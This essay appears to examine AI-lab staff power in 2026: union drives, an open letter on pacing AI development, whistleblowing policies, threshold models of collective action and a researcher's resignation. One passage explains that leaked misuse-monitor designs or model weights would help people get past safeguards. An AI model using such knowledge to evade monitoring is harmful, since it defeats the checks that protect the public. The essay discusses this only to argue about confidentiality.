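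Few other technology workers are in as strong a position as AI researchers. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes mass layoffs and algorithmic surveillance across the industry, affecting full-time engineers as well as contractors. AI researchers may not be exempt for long. Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that they are trying to build systems that can do their own jobs, and will lose their bargaining power if they succeed. Alexander thinks this could begin as soon as 2027. If Lovely and Alexander are right, someone who stays quiet now in order to have more influence later may end up with less.

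Organising also makes a later leak more dangerous for the employee. Alexander warns that a common mistake is to complain internally and then go to a journalist, because the company can guess who the source is. He directs people considering disclosure or resignation to Psst, a nonprofit that gives technology workers legal advice.

### What American labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A company may not fire them for discussing demands or striking over those conditions, but it may fire them for striking over something else.

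Many safety demands are legally protected, or close to it. Alexander lists audit requirements, the staffing of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers, and he argues that automated AI research is plainly a workplace matter because it would replace researchers. A strike against selling a model to a particular customer would be much harder to defend, as would a strike on the ground that AI might kill everyone, employees included. As Alexander understands it, a general catastrophe counts as a workplace matter only if it would harm working conditions more than it harmed everything else.

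He gives little weight to these limits because he thinks companies would not dare to fire dozens of researchers at once. But he omits some that could matter. The Act does not cover supervisors, and a senior researcher who directs other people's work may well be one. Publicly criticising a product is also risky. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. A researcher who denounced a model as unsafe without connecting this to working conditions could be in a similar position.

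Agreements between the staff of rival companies also raise an antitrust problem. Antitrust law gives unions more freedom to cooperate than it gives companies, so Alexander thinks staff could arrange a slowdown that executives could not. But the Supreme Court held in 1945 that unions lose their exemption when they join with businesses to suppress competition. Alexander admits that the looped-transformer example may be borderline legal, especially if the two chief executives had quietly encouraged it.

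### A statement that executives could sign

Staff of rival AI companies showed in July 2026 that they could act together. "Pacing the Frontier" was published on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. At publication, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

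The signatories were not a group of junior rebels. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on the first evening, dividing the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

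| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, since the LinkedIn totals cover whole companies and the organisers seem to have concentrated on well-known people.

Executives could sign because the statement committed their companies to nothing at the time. It was a request to the government about preparing for a slowdown that might never come. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. The statement also described how a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, a problem executives themselves complain about. Mowshowitz admired the drafting, including the use of "pacing" instead of "pause"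 and the omission of human extinction, because it let people with quite different views sign. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

The statement is therefore weak evidence of staff power. It showed employees how many colleagues were worried, which could make later organising easier, but it did not require any executive to give way. Petitions against a company's own plans have done worse. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed one against software that records their computer use to train AI models. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Over 600 Google employees objected to classified work for the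 Pentagon, but Google signed the agreement anyway.

Emily Mazo of Columbia University, who studies technology workers, told Bansal that an earlier generation of these workers learned the same lesson. Between about 2014 and 2019, they mostly protested over social issues, and their employers ignored them or retaliated. Many then turned to unions and to demands about their own working conditions.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

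Staff at Google DeepMind's London office have taken organising further than anyone else at a leading AI company. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members there had voted to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. Only existing members voted, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionise" among the staff as a whole.

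The CWU and another union, Unite, asked to represent at least 1,000 people at Google. They wanted the company to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore the promise it dropped in 2025 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said management had ignored petitions with hundreds of signatures and given "non-answers" at staff meetings. If talks also failed, staff might hold a research strike, in which they would stop improving Google's Gemini models.

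Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days, which they could extend, before the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a state body, to order recognition (Reuters, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). By 1 December, Google still had not recognised a union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that about 1,200 London staff would soon vote and that organisers hoped for a turnout above half. Meanwhile, a new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google had agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

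The organisers could easily lose. At the British offices of the games company Rockstar, 75.3% of voters rejected a union in November, on a turnout of 93.2% (Inquisitr, *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition*, 2026). Rockstar had fired 31 union members a year earlier, so fear may have affected the result, but the ballot shows how much the views of keen members can differ from those of other staff.

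Winning recognition might not give them what they most want either. DeepMind's management argues that the union could bargain only over hours and holiday pay. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists a wider range of subjects for collective agreements, including the "allocation of work or duties". A right to refuse military projects could fall under that. But when the state orders recognition against an employer's wishes, the duty to bargain normally covers only pay, hours and holidays, and the company would have to agree to discuss anything else. Most collective agreements in Britain are also unenforceable in court, so a union whose employer breaks one has to rely on industrial action.

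The right to refuse military work is a more realistic aim than an end to military contracts. It would protect the person who objects, but Google could still give the work to somebody else. It would constrain Google only if nobody with the necessary skills was willing to do the project.

### Whether insiders get absorbed

In a 1995 article, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully used the term "tempered radicals" for people who are committed to their organisation and also to a cause at odds with its culture. These people tend to work through small wins, changes modest enough to get past colleagues who would resist a larger demand. In a 2016 review of research on activism in and around organisations, Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta described a trade-off for insiders, who know how the organisation makes decisions and whom they need to persuade, but depend on it for their living, which discourages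 them from using disruptive tactics.

The usual objection to staying, which Meyerson and Scully took seriously, is that people who postpone a fight until they are senior enough to win it may have adopted their employer's priorities by then. Hirschman described a more subtle version among officials who doubted the Vietnam War. President Johnson's circle tolerated them as official dissenters, which eased everyone's conscience and made their objections predictable enough to discount.

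DeepMind's founders, who had far more power as insiders than any researcher now has, are a discouraging example. Lovely recounts that when they sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down a larger offer from Facebook and secured a contract promising that the military would never use their technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence. The board met once. In 2017 the founders tried to break away, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and stock awards. In 2025 one of them, Demis Hassabis, helped announce that Google was loosening its rules on how people could use its AI.

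Supporters of organising can reply that the founders bargained in private, and that no larger group inside the company could make Google keep its promises. Meyerson and Scully advised keeping close ties with people outside the organisation who share the cause, since they can notice when an insider begins to drift from it. A union with members at other companies, an outside evaluator or former colleagues could do this.

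The dispute over DeepMind's contracts in autumn 2026 suggests how people inside and outside the company can help each other. Researchers in Britain had signed a clause that barred them for life from criticising Google. In September, Kirsch raised it internally through a protected disclosure, a complaint for which the law forbids retaliation, and by his account nothing changed. He resigned in October. On the 21st he published the clause, and Liguori, who had also resigned, spoke about it to the BBC. Remaining staff checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

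Google then removed the lifetime ban from contracts for new hires, but as of early November it had not rewritten existing ones. As with OpenAI's exit papers, the company made a small concession on contract terms, and its military work continued. Liguori had organised for a year before she left, and had helped run a demonstration outside the office in February. She concluded that petitions were not enough and said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

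## The companies' case for confidentiality and internal reporting

Kirsch says that complaining internally about Google's gag clause changed nothing. AI companies still want staff to bring concerns to them first, partly to avoid embarrassment, but also because some of what staff know is dangerous to publish and colleagues argue more freely in private. A single employee rarely sees all the evidence and was not elected to decide for the public.

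### Security secrets and commercial secrets

OpenAI's current whistleblowing rules, published in January 2026, distinguish raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. They forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and OpenAI justifies the ban by its technology's implications for American national security (OpenAI, 2026). This conflates the argument for protecting trade secrets with the argument for protecting national security, although the two cover different information.

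The security argument is that some information would help people do harm if it leaked. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that OpenAI shared confidential material with the British government's AI Security Institute so that it could test the safeguards on GPT-5.5. The material included the design of the system that monitors for misuse, an internal policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models. Anyone who had it would find it easier to get past the safeguards. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are even more sensitive, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters. Such leaks are just as dangerous when the leaker means well. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that British and American government testers sometimes prefer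 not to publish their full findings.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is that rivals could use information a company has paid to learn, such as training methods, running costs and customer lists. This can be partly a safety argument, since a careful developer whose methods leak may lose its lead to a careless one. Usually, though, shareholders bear the loss, and a company has an incentive to call any awkward fact a trade secret. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, however, which contains such protections.

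The security argument covers a working method for defeating a filter, and the commercial argument covers a customer list. Both may cover a new training technique, because a hostile state could use it as easily as a competitor could. But neither covers much of what AI staff have made public. Neither OpenAI's exit agreement nor Leike's complaint that his team lacked computing power was useful to a criminal or a rival. If an employee revealed that evaluators had four days with a model instead of twenty, that would not be useful to them either.

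Both arguments are also much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to a regulator. OpenAI accepts this in practice, since it lets staff report to public authorities without telling the company.

### Trust, partial knowledge and the lack of a mandate

A researcher who thinks a safety test is worthless should be able to tell the team so in writing without worrying that the message will reach the press. If colleagues expect leaks, they will probably write less down and invite fewer people to important meetings. They may well leave out safety staff, whom they see as most likely to talk. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, executives also fear that protecting whistleblowers could make their companies unmanageable. OpenAI appealed to trust when it defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

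Fear of managers can stifle debate as well. In an anonymous survey by AIWI, one AI insider expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Fear would also make leaks rare, which weakens the Future of Life Institute's reasoning that few leaks are a sign of a healthy company whose managers fix problems internally.

Companies can also argue that an employee may know only some of the relevant facts. Suppose an engineer sees a test in which a model gave detailed help with a pathogen. She may not know that the testers had removed its filters on purpose, or that another team fixed the fault a week later. If she goes to a journalist, the company may be unable to correct her without revealing more. This is a good reason for her to ask colleagues first, but a weaker reason to leave the judgement to managers, who may know the launch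 schedule well but little about the test. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An outside expert can tell the engineer whether such a result would be alarming, but not what the other team has fixed.

Another objection is that staff lack a mandate, because AI researchers are a small and unusual group who are not accountable to voters. If a few dozen of them could stop a product by striking or leaking, they would be deciding a public question for many millions of people, some of whom may want the product. The executives are also unelected, but that does not give the staff a mandate.

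A better reply is that the objection's force depends on what the employee does. Someone who tells a regulator that a company has broken its safety framework leaves the decision to officials who do have a mandate, and who may not have known there was a decision to make. Someone who publishes a model's weights makes an irreversible decision for everyone. An individual who refuses a task decides only what they will do, but if enough people with rare skills refuse together, they also decide what the company can do. The objection therefore counts heavily against irreversible leaks and to some extent against strikes like those Alexander proposes, but it barely applies to reports to public authorities.

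### How OpenAI's channel works

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The original was three pages long and the January 2026 version is thirteen. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy that any leading AI company had published.

OpenAI's policy (2026) opens the channel to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

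The procedure depends on the kind of concern. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, which includes intentionally breaching OpenAI's AI safety policies and leaking to the media. Staff can therefore use the channel to report a colleague who has talked to a journalist. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, whether or not it breaks a law. OpenAI's examples include breaches of its safety framework (the Preparedness Framework) and gaps in testing before a launch.

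OpenAI would like staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary discussion, because judging such concerns can be "a high context endeavor". But staff can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that Compliance manages. People can report anonymously, and Compliance can send them questions through the hotline without learning who they are.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct complaint within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams. The investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who complained should normally get an update within 30 days. In retaliation or harassment cases, OpenAI may check on them again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

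OpenAI reviews safety concerns, but says these reviews are not formal investigations. Compliance consults people who know the subject and asks whether the right decision makers have decided, or are deciding, with enough information. If so, it can close the matter. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the procedure for misconduct. OpenAI promises that Compliance will follow up on a safety concern and say when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

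OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that there is a problem. The ban covers dismissal, demotion, harassment and subtler treatment such as deliberate isolation. It does not cover "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who received a poor review soon after complaining might struggle to show that it was retaliation. Staff may also report to regulators, law enforcement and Congress. OpenAI's list of outside authorities does not include journalists, though according to the European appendix, EU law can protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public.

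AIWI warns that such promises may not be enforceable in court. In the United States, an internal policy creates no legal rights unless the company explicitly says it does, and employment contracts usually let the employer dismiss staff at will.

### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 signatories began asking six AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, along with figures on how many reports they received, how they resolved them and how many people suffered retaliation. Only OpenAI had published a policy by then. AIWI's *AI Companies* notes that large firms in other industries, including ASML and Heineken, publish theirs, and that 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on their cases. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

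Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Its rules on other misconduct are still private. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about a possible breach. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements.

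The other four companies had still not published their policies by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index. The institute rated each developer from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of them from international standards for whistleblowing systems.

| Developer | What it had published by June 2026 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
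| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct that refers to a private policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | Statement that staff may warn government agencies | 1.0 |
| Mistral | Statement that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 |

The small differences among the top-rated companies mean little. Google's rating depends heavily on what the company told the Future of Life Institute in a survey. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy clearly provides for it. Missing information also counted as zero, so a low rating may reflect secrecy as much as a poor system. None of the nine developers in the index scored any points for measuring how well its system works or for having an outsider certify it.

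How much the campaign achieved is unclear. OpenAI's revision at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but the company told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. But less than three months earlier, California had passed SB 53, which requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel.

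### Evidence from corporate hotlines

The best evidence for internal reporting comes from outside the AI industry. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US-listed companies. The records covered about 15 years and came from NAVEX, according to JD Supra. NAVEX sells reporting systems, and Anthropic uses one for its anonymous channel.

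For each report, Stubben and Welch had data on how much information it contained, how extensively managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended. They treated a company's system as more active if more employees used it and gave more information.

Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* points out that many complaints could mean a company is badly run, while few could mean staff think complaining is futile. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more complaints had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. According to an interview with Welch in the FCPA Compliance Report, companies with robust systems also had lower settlement costs, higher returns on their assets and fewer whistleblower reports to outside bodies.

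These are correlations, and good management could explain both the heavy hotline use and the lack of lawsuits. Outside reports may have dropped because managers fixed the problems, or because they persuaded people not to pursue them.

Applying the results to AI safety is harder still. Fines and lawsuits measure harm only where the law makes a practice costly. An AI company that skips a test no law requires will probably face neither, however well its hotline worked. Managers may also have less incentive to act on a safety report. Stopping accounting fraud early can save a company a large penalty, so its interests largely match the whistleblower's, but testing a model for another month may save it nothing and lose it a month's sales. The largest group of reports in the study concerned human resources problems, which usually cost far less to fix than delaying a major product would.

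### Whether the costliest complaints get through

Critics of internal channels expect companies to deal with complaints that are easy to act on and filter out those that aren't, because the people who run the channels answer to the executives. At OpenAI this could happen without bad faith. Suppose a researcher reports that the company is about to release a model after too little testing, but the chief executive and the safety advisers have already discussed that concern and decided to go ahead. Compliance can then close the matter, even if the researcher thinks the decision is reckless, because the right people made it with enough information.

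The procedure is therefore much better at catching problems that leaders don't know about than decisions they made knowingly. AIWI advises insiders considering an internal report to think about how likely it is that senior managers are unaware of the issue. It found no appeals process in OpenAI's policy, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

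Reporting internally can also be risky. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported inside their companies. That figure alone exaggerates the danger, because most people report internally first. About 75% of those who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had done so. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would face roughly six times the risk of retaliation that others face, rather than the nineteen times implied by the 95% figure alone. This is only a rough correction, because the two groups are different. Part of the remaining gap is probably because employers cannot punish people they have not identified.

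Direct access to the board is one possible remedy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but its policy does not list either as a contact. Access would help most when the directors had not already approved the launch.

Internal auditors who report to the board could test the critics' suspicion by reviewing the safety concerns that Compliance had closed and checking whether it dismissed those that would have delayed a launch more often than those that were easy to address. OpenAI may notify its board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct allegations, but its procedure for safety concerns does not mention the committee. Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of how well it follows its reporting policy. If it published the results, outsiders could begin to judge whether its reporting channel works.

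Letting independent evaluators talk to staff addresses more of the companies' own arguments. An Anthropic employee can tell METR's researchers about a skipped test without sending any secrets outside. The researchers can then ask other teams whether the employee has missed something, since one person may know only part of the story. Anthropic also has less power to suppress a complaint that would be expensive to act on than OpenAI has under its more restrictive terms with Apollo.

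Evaluators also depend on staff to tell them when a company has misled them. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, Google and Meta full marks for protecting people who report such deception, and OpenAI two out of ten. OpenAI told the institute that its policies explicitly covered four of the five kinds of concern listed in its survey, but not misleading communications to outsiders such as regulators and evaluators. An OpenAI employee who saw colleagues mislead Apollo could still report it, but might first have to persuade Compliance that it counted as misconduct or a safety concern.

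## Whether one open act brings others out

Within days of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, staff at three companies publicly voiced similar fears under their own names. Earlier resignations over safety had drawn much less open support from remaining staff. Sociologists and economists have tried for decades to explain why one open act sometimes prompts many others but more often prompts none.

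### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person, who will then act too. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured ones, because being one of a few strikers is more dangerous for untenured teachers.

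He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

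The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let *F(x)* be the share of the group with thresholds of *x* or less, and let *r(t)* be the share who have acted by time *t*. Then *r(t+1) = F(r(t))*, and the process stops when *F(r) = r*. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 in a group of 100, and found that about six people rioted if the standard deviation was just under 12.2 and nearly everyone did if it was just over.

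For AI staff, acting might mean publicly criticising their employer's safety conduct. Staff at two companies could hold the same opinions on average and still react very differently to the same resignation. Colleagues who stay silent after someone quits may still agree with that person, and if many speak up, they may have held the same views for years.

People also give more weight to those they know. In another of Granovetter's examples, friends count twice as much as strangers. A man with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting. He knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those have joined, so he perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins too.

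Real groups are probably less fragile than the 100 people in the square. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reexamined the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. For example, someone with a threshold of 2 might act on impulse after seeing only one other person act, which would allow the chain to continue.

### Hidden views and common knowledge

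Granovetter mainly studied what people do when they can see what others are doing, while the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people hide what they think. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*, Kuran defines a private preference as what someone would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they convey to others. Preference falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from the private one.

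Kuran used this idea in *Now out of Never* (1991) to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. He argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments had misled one another, and even themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Their silence made the governments look invincible, but it also meant that opposition could grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

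The first person to speak out can't know whether anyone will follow. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gives the example of Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Tens of other people had done the same without starting a revolt, but this time a video spread widely and enough Tunisians could relate to him. Kuran concludes that nobody can know in advance which event will start the process. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test on a single case, because a supporter can find thresholds that would explain the outcome whether or not a resignation leads many others to act.

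Staff also need to know what their colleagues know. Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, both think a safety test was inadequate, and each would say so publicly only if the other did. Each learns from a different friend that the other agrees. But Ana doesn't know that Ben knows her view, so she may expect him to keep quiet, and then she will too.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Ana and Ben both state their views in a meeting, those views immediately become common knowledge between them, because each sees the other listening. A very widely read post comes close to creating common knowledge, because an employee who has read it can be fairly sure that her colleagues have read it too, and that they assume she has.

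### Experiments on tipping points

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40% of the group. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members formed random pairs, and both partners typed a name for a face on the screen. Partners earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices. Every group soon settled on a single name.

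The researchers then added confederates who kept using a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups, one extra confederate turned failure into success.

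Centola and colleagues warned that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, it depends partly on how many past encounters people take into account, and people with short memories switch more easily. The players also had little reason to care which name the group adopted, because they wanted only to match their partners.

A later experiment more closely resembled a harmful norm. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, a working paper that PNAS published in 2021, studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them of 20 people. In each period, the students formed random pairs and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but over time more and more students earned more from green, until all did. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in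 the group chose the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

The tipping threshold in this game is *0.5 − 0.5(b/p)*, where *b* is the gain from choosing the colour one prefers and *p* is the maximum penalty. Once more than that share of the group has switched, switching is the better choice even for someone who thinks their own choice influences nobody. The threshold is 43% if the gain is 14% of the penalty, and 30% if the gain is 40% of the penalty. The researchers predicted that groups would switch if the threshold was below about 35% and would otherwise stay with blue.

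| What the researchers changed | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from choosing the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour students preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information on what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
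| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest backers of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. When students could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and raised it over time, partly, it seems, to avoid the cost of a transition. They were especially likely to raise it after losing money themselves. People who suffer under a norm may therefore help enforce it.

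The poll's effect is the most interesting result for AI staff. None of the baseline groups switched, even though the students knew how fast preferences were changing and could work out that most of their group would soon prefer green. A poll in the fourteenth period moved five groups out of six to green, probably because it made students expect the others to act. Instant feedback, by contrast, reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because students quickly saw that most others were still choosing blue. A critical post that no colleague supports might discourage the next critic in the same way.

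Most of the students who successfully started a change would still have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

### How a job differs from a laboratory

The students in San Diego earned an average of $36.10 each. Anthropic's initial valuation was $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An employee who offended the company that autumn could have been risking far more than the students earned. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a model, built for a different setting, in which large personal sacrifices make tipping less likely. In that model, the same intervention can tip a group, do very little or cause a backlash, depending on what the group's members care about.

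The source of the penalty matters as well as its size. In the colour game, students lost money when they failed to match one another, so once most had switched, the penalty fell mainly on those who hadn't. This is why the tipping threshold is always below 50% when there is something to gain. By contrast, a company could still dismiss critics after 60% of its staff had spoken out, although it would find it hard to dismiss them all. Some employees may therefore have thresholds well above 50%, and some may never speak out.

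The students could also return to blue in the next period, but an employee cannot take back a public accusation. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, the confederates had no more status than the other players, whereas in a company a team leader's opinion may count for more than those of 20 junior staff. The experiment's 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many AI researchers must speak before the rest do. The experiments better support the more general claim that a group can stay stuck even though most of its members want to change, and can then change quickly.

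### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he resigned on X on Tuesday 8 September, two months before his equity would have vested. He said he was leaving the industry.

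A researcher who quit Anthropic wrote of it and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

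Coxon wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). He was claiming that there was preference falsification at the top of the companies, meaning that people hid their real views in public. He ended by asking researchers at his own and other labs whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to a translation in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to control the pace, but less hopeful about preventing a global race.

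Huamani reported that the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) act as people intend, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. Nolan quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks also wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

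Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's post and Marks about six hours after it, according to the timestamps X encodes in post IDs. Julie Steele of OpenAI said that week that AI companies needed to slow down. That Friday, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", whether through near-term or long-term risks.

One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called it a good thing, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. Staff at several companies had been discussing their fears in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some joked that they had lost count of their chats. Members of a chat knew what the others in it thought, so they were less isolated than Kuran's East Europeans. But they could not be sure what colleagues outside it thought, or whether anyone would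 support them in public.

Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". That may overstate the change, because Anthropic's leaders had warned of rogue AI for years, so saying that AI might kill everyone did not by itself break the norm of silence. Hubinger went further when he said that his employer had no plan. But in the words the press quoted, none of the four repeated Coxon's charge that the companies were acting irresponsibly.

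No one has published a count of how many staff spoke. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees on LinkedIn that summer, so a quarter would be 1,400 people. Even if only researchers are counted, a few named statements are far from a majority. The statements may show that speaking had become safer for well-known researchers, without showing much about the risk to a junior engineer on a visa.

### Resignations that did not spread in the same way

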